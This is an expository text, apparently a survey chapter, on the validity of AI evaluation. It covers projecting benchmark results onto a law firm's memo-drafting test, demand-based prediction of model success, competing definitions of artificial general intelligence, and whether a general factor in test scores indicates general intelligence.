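Both studies concern "legal tasks", but they differ in every row. Reynolds uses an invented case to show how this can mislead. A model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an application's drafts. Both figures are right, but neither study measured omissions. If the application overlooks a binding case in a fifth of its searches, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include their own search, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously defective.

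Something similar has happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on reliable databases. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

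A chain can fail even when all five points match. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of its draft and $Z$ the state of the memo after review. To predict the final memo from the score, we need

$$\Pr(Z\mid B)=\sum_d \Pr(Z\mid D=d,B)\,\Pr(D=d\mid B)$$

A study that pools the drafts of several systems measures how well review works on average, $\Pr(Z\mid D)$. We can substitute this for $\Pr(Z\mid D,B)$ if review works equally well for high-scoring and low-scoring systems, but it may not. Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts, of which 10 of the high scorer's and 40 of the low scorer's are defective, and reviewers catch 90% of the 50 defective drafts. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that review will miss one defective memo from the high scorer and four from the low scorer. But if the high scorer's defects are mostly omitted cases, which are hard to notice, reviewers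 might catch only 6 of its 10 defective drafts and 39 of the low scorer's 40, which is still 90% overall. Review would then miss four defective memos from the high scorer and one from the low scorer, the reverse of the prediction.

### A law firm's test

Reynolds works through a longer example with invented data. An employment-law group in Ontario wants an AI application to draft one-page research memos, which lawyers will check line by line. Each memo would address either whether a contract's termination clause is enforceable or how much notice a dismissed employee should get.

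The firm takes 200 requests of each kind, no two from the same client file. Before the application writes anything, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The application then writes two drafts per request, one from its normal search results and one after the firm has put similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the results. A memo is defective if a cited source can't be found, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if a listed authority is missing.

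The firm will tolerate defects in up to 3% of reviewed memos. It decides in advance that a use is supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo has a citation that can't be traced to a source. The use is defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or if any final memo has such a citation. Otherwise, the use is unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Dead citations left | Verdict |
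|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, altered | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, altered | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The upper bound in the first row is the true defect rate $p$ at which a sample would contain no more than one defect only 5% of the time:

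$$(1-p)^{200}+200\,p\,(1-p)^{199}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 2.35\%$$

One more defect lifts the bound above 3%, so the second row is unresolved even though only 1% of its memos were defective. Eight more memos without a defect would have brought the bound under 3%. But a firm that keeps adding cases until it gets the verdict it wants has the stopping problem that worries Mayo, so it should plan any new sample beforehand.

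The firm now has good grounds to use the application for termination clauses, provided lawyers review every memo. It has no grounds for skipping the review, since 19% of the drafts were defective. The result also does not extend to a later version of the model or to requests about notice periods, even though those requests are "employment law" too.

The study also does not validate the developer's benchmark. The firm tested one application with one benchmark score, and a score that is the same for all 400 requests cannot explain why some memos failed. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests. Reynolds calls the relation between the two studies "replacement" because the firm's own evidence takes the place of the benchmark. That evidence may be all the firm needs, but an advertisement that cited both studies as proof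 of legal reasoning would be misleading.

### Is this already in Kane?

One could object that Reynolds only restates part of Kane's theory, since a complete argument of the kind Kane asks for would already include the assumption that one study's result is what the next study needs.

Reynolds largely concedes the point. He says his principle does not fill a gap in Kane's theory, but that evaluators need help applying the theory. Kane writes that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the links connect. With AI, a developer, an outside tester and a customer often produce the evidence separately, and someone combines it afterwards. Reynolds offers a procedure for checking whether the pieces of evidence fit together.

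This is a fair answer, but it means the proposal's practical value depends on whether evaluators who use the procedure catch more mistakes than those who don't. Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has tested this. He also admits that the procedure relies on people who know the field to list the differences that might matter, and that an evaluator can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes, although declaring the claim in advance makes this harder.

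### Reading a total as general capability

Some evaluators test a system in many domains and add up the results, as in one proposed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Reynolds sets three conditions for treating such a total as a measure of general capability.

The scores need a common scale before they are added. Even if law and mathematics are both marked from 0 to 100, five points in law may not be the same improvement as five points in mathematics. Equal weights don't solve this, because if systems range from 20 to 90 in mathematics but only from 70 to 75 in law, their ranking by total score will mostly reflect mathematics.

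An average across domains also allows strength in one to make up for failure in another, and whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A system that scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has the same average as one that scores 81 in all ten. If the tenth domain is long-term memory, the first system may be useless for any job that lasts more than a day. In the law firm's test, no amount of success with termination clauses could make up for a dead citation in a memo about notice periods.

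Finally, the extension from tested cases to new ones needs support. A total score can meet the other two conditions and still predict performance on unfamiliar tasks poorly, or fail them and predict a particular outcome well. Reynolds considers correlations between domains better evidence than the number of domains, but they too describe only the systems and tests in the sample.

Averages can also hide information that the next evaluator needs. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median shift in the overall score was only 0.7 percentage points because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The average size of the shift on individual questions had a median of almost 7 points. A buyer whose documents are full of irrelevant text would want to know which questions got worse.

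### Predicting success from demands and abilities

Researchers can try to build a general method for making projections instead of auditing each one. Burden, who pointed out that reasoning has no measure of difficulty as convenient as the width of a maze, contributed to the most ambitious attempt to supply one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in April (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

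Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing what one doesn't know, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is, as a guard against memorisation, and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level $l$, which means one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

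OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, drawn from 20 benchmarks, on every scale. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated it using only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more hard questions would push that figure below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. Unlike abilities in item response theory, this estimate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

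Comparing abilities with demands can explain results that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark, although people describe all three as tests of reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K questions require level 2 or less, while the hard OlymMATH questions often require 4 or 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than even the easy version of OlymMATH, but it demands a lot of scientific knowledge. None of the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues checked both covered a range of levels on the intended abilities and demanded little of any others.

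To predict success on individual questions, they trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the demand ratings and the model's past results. They compared it with two predictors that worked from the text of the question. They measured success by AUC (0.5 for guessing), which here is the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

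| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word statistics | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than a fine-tuned language model, though they required far fewer resources. Their advantage appeared on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the predictor based on word statistics did no better than guessing. Even on those benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from the demand ratings differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average.

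The size of the drop varied between models, which is not visible in the averages. For GPT-4o, the AUC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and it also fell substantially for the other reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their questions covered too few combinations of demands and too few were hard enough for the best models. They expect better coverage to close the gap, but they have not shown that it would. The strongest models today are far ahead of o1, so the shortage of hard questions is now more serious. A May 2026 copy of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project page still showed *ADeLe v1.0*, the first version of the question set.

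The scales have two less obvious weaknesses. The researchers intend a question at level 6 to be twice as demanding as one at level 3, but they have not calibrated the levels against how many people can answer the questions. They also add an artificial point at level 20 when fitting each ability curve, assuming that every model always fails there, and give it half of the total weight. This has little effect where there are plenty of real data, but estimates of ability above 5 depend partly on that assumption.

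The best predictions also come from a predictor that has learned which combinations of demands went with success in one model's past results, rather than from the ability estimates. *Beyond the high score* (2025) objects to predictors of this general kind because what they learn depends on the mix of tasks in the test, and a capability should not depend on that mix. The success of the predictions is therefore only indirect evidence that the ability scores measure something real.

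The unfamiliar benchmarks were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, so every question was text with an answer that software could mark. Of the factors on Reynolds's list, the population of cases changed, while the system, the conditions and the kind of outcome stayed much the same. The results therefore support predictions from one exam-like test to another much more strongly than predictions about a week of office work.

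Other researchers have looked for easier ways to predict success on a new task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied models that predict outcomes from tables of data without any training examples. GPT-4o's average confidence on a task predicted its performance well, but average confidence was a much weaker predictor for the other models. Researchers may therefore need to retest a method that works for one model before relying on it for another.

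### Can a finite set of tests establish generality?

Suppose a system passes a much larger battery, with tasks in law, mathematics, coding, spatial reasoning and a hundred other domains. It may be generally capable, or it may be capable only when the interface is familiar, the task is short and nothing changes while it works. If every test met those conditions, the results fit both descriptions, as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". The testers can add long tasks and changing ones, which would rule out the second description. But any finite battery keeps some conditions fixed, so there will always be another description that limits the system's ability to those conditions and still fits the results. Reynolds concludes that covering more domains does not by itself show that a system can do tasks unlike those in the battery.

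This is logically correct, but it applies to every finite battery of tests, however well designed, so it is a weak objection to any particular system. No exam proves that a person could cope with every possible task either. A critic who wants to cast doubt on a system's results has to name a plausible rival description, such as that the system succeeds only at short tasks, and say what it predicts.

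Testers can establish a more modest kind of generality by sampling tasks at random. If they draw 300 tasks from a list of 20,000 office tasks and a system completes them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would fail at fewer than about 1% of the tasks on the list. This requires no theory of intelligence, because if the system's ability were narrower, the sample would probably have included tasks it failed. But the result holds only for that list and those test conditions, and 1% of the list is still 200 tasks, which could include every task in one occupation.

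Reynolds describes how evaluators could extend such a claim step by step. They might show that benchmark results predict performance on real tasks across several independently built systems, then that performance on those tasks predicts the quality of finished work at several workplaces, and then that the relation still holds six months later. Each study has to start from the cases the previous one reached and carry its uncertainty forward, so the conclusion extends only as far as the chain of studies does.

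This is slow work, and developers may replace a model before anyone has finished testing it. Reynolds replies that evaluators need to revisit only the steps that a new version affects. They can usually keep their task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules, but they need new evidence about what the new model does. If the developer won't say what has changed, evaluators have to repeat more of the tests or limit their claims.

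## Definitions of general intelligence and what would test them

Testing a system on a random sample from a list of 20,000 office tasks can support a claim about the whole list without any theory of intelligence. But people who call a system generally intelligent usually mean more than success on a list, and their definition determines which tests are relevant. The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could do essentially any work that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

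Researchers have since proposed several more precise definitions. Applying one to a system gives a hypothesis that test results might support or refute. But every definition includes choices that no test could settle, such as how much weight to give each ability.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from experts' informal definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

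$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

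Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Weighting environments by simplicity favours agents that expect simple patterns.

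IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. A crude program that records which actions have worked would score higher, since it could learn something in most environments. This ordering seems right for a measure of general ability. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure, though it welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments.

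Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment. To find that program, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those may run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although they can only check for some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

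A finite test could still refute some claims about the score. The environments' weights add up to at most 1, and an environment described by a three-bit program has a weight of at least 1/8. An agent that would earn nothing in that environment therefore cannot score above 7/8.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, that language is set by an idealised computer called the reference machine. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines' languages. But a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

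*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. Its example is an environment where one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings nothing. On some reference machine, the program for this environment is so short that the environment receives 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent then scores above 0.999 on that machine if it makes the right first choice, and below 0.001 if it makes the wrong one.

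This construction can be used to lower any agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it was built for, but Leike and Hutter push its score almost to zero by picking a machine that punishes its first action. They also prove that for any strategy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

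These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A 2010 attempt to find a stable average over all machines failed because none exists. Requiring a short translator to some agreed machine still leaves us to choose the agreed machine. The claim "agent A is more intelligent than agent B" has a definite meaning once we choose a machine, but no experiment can show which one to choose. Burden's maze-solver had a similar problem, since its score depended on the mix of mazes.

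### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence depends only on an agent's results, so an impossibly large look-up table of answers would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

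He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. With enough training examples, or enough rules written in by hand, they can make a system good at almost any fixed task. Its skill then shows how much they put in. In a much simplified form, his measure is

$$I=\text{average over tasks of}\;\; w\times\frac{G}{P+E}$$

where $w$ is the value placed on reaching a given level of skill at the task. $G$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that a learner could not simply take from the training examples. $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system at the start, and $E$ for the relevant information it gained from experience.

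Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new board game, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1 for both, but the first has experience of 0.1 and the second 0.4. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first system $0.5/0.2=2.5$ and the second $0.5/0.5=1$. A test of playing strength alone would rate them equal. The look-up table scores poorly on this measure because its priors already contain the answers.

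Chollet defined these quantities with the same theory of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter used, so nobody can compute them exactly either. For language models, estimating how much of a solution the model already had also requires knowing its training data, which the main developers keep secret. We need the total of the model's "priors" and "experience", but it matters little which of the two we call its training, because the formula adds them.

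Chollet proposed testing systems on unfamiliar puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, such as what objects are and how to count. He built a benchmark of this kind, ARC, whose later versions figure in the 2026 dispute over general intelligence. Under his definition, if a system needed thousands of examples to learn what people learn from three, that would be evidence against the claim that it is highly intelligent. Someone still has to choose the range of tasks and the value of each. Chollet accepted this because he thought that no measure of intelligence makes sense without a stated range, and he chose tasks that matter to people.

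### Levels of performance and generality

A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a looser scheme in 2023, *Levels of AGI*. It rates a system separately on how well it performs and how widely. A narrow system handles a clearly limited set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "no AI":

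| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and her colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. A "Competent AGI" would have to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and they thought no system had yet done so.

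If testers had an agreed list of cognitive tasks, they could use random sampling to check whether a system reaches the required level on most of them. If it did so on 70 of 100 sampled tasks, the Wilson interval for its share of the whole list would run from about 60% to 78%, which supports the claim. A result of 30 would refute it. But the 2023 scheme does not include such a list, and adding more tasks of a kind the system does badly could reverse the result. The scheme also does not define who counts as skilled at a task, and the choice of definition could move the 50th percentile a long way.

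### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

In October 2025, a group of 33 researchers tried to settle which abilities matter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which is also Freiesleben's starting point. Each ability counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

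| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

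GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as what a user told it the day before. Both models lost marks on retrieval because they hallucinated.

Legg and Hutter objected in 2007 to testing machines with batteries made for people. Such tests assume that the test taker is not just a collection of routines for answering common test questions, which may be false of a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. They let anyone test a system with the best material available, and they advise rephrasing questions to guard against contamination. As a result, two graders may give the same system different scores.

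Much of the scoring is convention, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Keeping a musical beat is worth 1% of the total score, the same as planning. The choice of abilities also affects the total. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory domains from a list of sixteen by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of their co-authors. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single domain. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

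The choice of weights doesn't affect what counts as AGI, because a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under any weighting. One ability below the maximum is enough to refute the claim that GPT-5 is an AGI in this sense. The weights do matter when people read GPT-5's 57% as a measure of how far the field has come, because its score could range from zero, with all the weight on memory storage, to 100%, with all of it on mathematics.

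### What an average hides

Like Reynolds, Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a total score can hide a complete failure in one ability, so they recommend publishing the score for every ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total instead. It uses a family of averages that a number $p$ makes more or less strict:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

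where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores for the separate abilities. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down further. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50. At $p=0$, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the result is 30, and at $p=-1$ it is 18. Fourati averages over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

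By a rough calculation, a system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would get about 38% under this strict standard, compared with 90% under the ordinary average. The range of $p$ is a convention, just as equal weights are. Fourati defends the 24% by noting that it is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a version of Chollet's benchmark. That is weak evidence, because two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing.

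The disagreement is partly factual. Fourati argues that a very weak ability holds back everything else, as limited working memory holds back reasoning in people. Developers often work around such weaknesses by giving a model a very long text to work from in place of a lasting memory, or a search engine in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Researchers could test Fourati's claim by giving long tasks to systems with similar average scores but different lowest scores. If the lowest score predicted success much better than the average did, Fourati's kind of total would be more informative, at least for such tasks.

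### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in March 2026, propose a framework of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. They do not publish a total score. They argue that earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

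Evaluators would test a system on several held-out tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still missing for many of the faculties, particularly metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

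Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but scoring above the median on all ten is much harder. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Even if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated 0.5, only one person in eleven would. Most people would therefore fail a test of general intelligence that required an above-median score on every faculty. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues may have the same problem, since they say that 100% represents mastery across all the tested abilities, which is more than a college degree implies.

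The two lists of ten also differ. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Unlike the other list, theirs has entries for social cognition and for metacognition. Both groups drew on research into human cognition, so that research is evidently compatible with more than one list.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system searches the internet for a historical date, we learn nothing about its memory. They suggest deciding case by case whether to allow tools, and giving human participants the same ones.

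Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty in their framework will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If a system with very poor attention, for example, did all such tasks well, that would count against including attention. They acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how the faculties relate to practical work.

### Generality without intelligence

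Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI evaluation should drop the concept of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests for it. Generality is the aim of building systems that do many tasks well. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence. Realism is the belief that a real inner property called intelligence explains success on tasks. They think evaluation needs only generality.

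They first define a system's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from some environment. This has the same form as the benchmark score that Burden criticised, and it depends on the mix of tasks in the same way. Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average is not enough, since one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore look at how success changes with difficulty. If $\psi(h)$ is a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$, and $\bar h$ is the average difficulty weighted by success, its spread $S$ and generality $\Gamma$ are

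$$S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh,\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}$$

A small spread is supposed to mean that the system succeeds on everything up to a certain difficulty and fails on everything harder.

Burden's mazes show that the formula can rate a more capable system as less general. If difficulty is measured by maze width, a system that solves every maze up to ten squares wide and none wider has a generality of about 0.11, while one that solves every maze up to twenty squares wide and none wider has a generality of about 0.04. The formula can therefore fairly compare only systems of similar ability. It also requires a scale of difficulty that covers all the tasks, which is hard to find outside mazes.

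The case against realism is partly empirical. Dhar and colleagues show that models with higher ARC scores do not necessarily do better on practical tasks or on LMArena, a website where users compare answers and pick the one they prefer. This is a good reason not to choose a model for office work by its ARC score, but it does not show that intelligence is unreal, because users' preferences may depend on style as well as ability.

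Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One fixes handball and badminton as the test tasks, and her robot fails at polo. Another aims for generality across all three sports and succeeds. But this engineer knew that polo was among the tasks. Someone has to decide which tasks belong to the environment, and that decision is more like choosing a fixed test set than Dhar and colleagues acknowledge.

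### One system under two definitions

A hypothetical system cannot process sound at all but earns full marks in the other nine abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. It outperforms 95% of skilled adults on tasks that use those nine abilities. For simplicity, we assume that cognitive tasks divide equally among the ten abilities.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Morris and her colleagues |
|---|---|---|
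| What has to be true | Full marks in all ten abilities | At least the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks |
| What the system does | Full marks in nine, zero in one | 95th percentile on nine-tenths of tasks |
| Verdict | 90%, not an AGI | Expert AGI |

The two definitions classify the system differently even though no one disputes the facts about it. One requires every ability and the other requires most tasks, so better tests would not resolve the disagreement. Chollet's definition cannot be applied, because the profile does not include how much training the system needed.

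The example also helps us judge which requirement is more sensible. A deaf adult might lose marks for auditory processing too, and we would not conclude that she lacked general intelligence. David Wechsler designed his intelligence tests partly because he thought older ones, which relied heavily on language, were unfair to deaf people. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A missing sense seems less serious than a missing memory, although each accounts for 10% of the AGI score.

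### Can a definition be wrong?

On one view, a definition can only be more or less useful. People may define "AGI" however they like if they do so clearly, and no experiment could prove them mistaken. Hendrycks and colleagues take roughly this attitude to their weights, and Burnell and colleagues take it to their taxonomy, which they call a starting point. Dhar and colleagues go further and recommend measuring something other than intelligence, because researchers have never agreed on what it is.

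A definition can still misdescribe a word that people already use. Legg and Hutter say that a definition of intelligence must describe something that could reasonably be called intelligence, so they built theirs from experts' definitions. By that standard, a version of their definition that ranked doing nothing near the top would be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument against a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which AGI is an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to check, but the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

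If intelligence is a real attribute that causes test scores, as Borsboom's account of validity requires, a definition of it can be wrong, just as it would be wrong to define heat as whatever makes people sweat. A realist who argues this way has to show that AI systems have such an attribute, and that it is one attribute rather than several. Psychologists have argued for a century over whether the correlations between people's test scores show that humans have a single such attribute.

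## Whether a general factor in test scores is evidence of general intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are very different. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single general ability, $g$, that helps with every test. Language models' benchmark scores also correlate positively, usually more strongly than people's test scores do. If the correlations between people's scores are good evidence that people have a general intelligence, the correlations between models' scores might be evidence that AI models have one too. Researchers would then not have to agree first on a list of abilities that general intelligence requires.

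### How a general factor comes out of correlations

In Spearman's model, a person's standardised score on test $j$ is

$$x_j=\lambda_j g+e_j$$

where the loading $\lambda_j$ says how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_j$ covers everything particular to that test. If the particular parts are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

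$$r_{jk}=\lambda_j\lambda_k$$

If a single general factor accounts for the correlations between tests, we can calculate each test's loading on that factor from the correlations. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates 0.72 with an arithmetic test and 0.63 with a puzzle test, and arithmetic correlates 0.56 with puzzles. The squared loading of vocabulary is then $0.72\times0.63/0.56=0.81$, so its loading is 0.9, and the loadings of arithmetic and puzzles are 0.8 and 0.7. The one-factor model can fit most sets of three positive correlations, so fitting these three is weak evidence for it. With a fourth test, the model makes predictions that can fail, such as $r_{12}r_{34}=r_{13}r_{24}$, where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2.

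For larger sets of tests, researchers use factor analysis, which estimates the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests, or principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. To decide how many factors to keep, many use parallel analysis. They generate random data of the same size and keep a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor usually does in random data.

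Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of $g$. Psychometric $g$ is a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores. Psychological $g$ is a cause of those correlations, such as the "mental energy" that Spearman suggested. Psychometric $g$ is well established in people. The first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, different sets of tests give $g$-factors that correlate above 0.95, and $g$ predicts job performance, education and health. But a summary can be stable and useful without being a cause, just as an index of share prices summarises a day's trading without moving the prices.

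### Thomson's overlapping processes

Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation in 1916: tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. Imagine a mind with 1,000 small, unrelated processes, each of which works better in some people than in others. Each test uses a random selection of them: 810 for vocabulary, 640 for arithmetic and 490 for puzzles. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 518 processes, and their correlation will be about

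$$\frac{518}{\sqrt{810\times640}}\approx0.72$$

By the same calculation, the other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56. These match the first example, but here no general ability produced them. We therefore cannot tell from the correlations alone whether Spearman or Thomson is right.

A third theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history. According to Krakauer, supporters of Thomson's theory and supporters of mutualism both accept a limited form of psychometric $g$ but deny psychological $g$.

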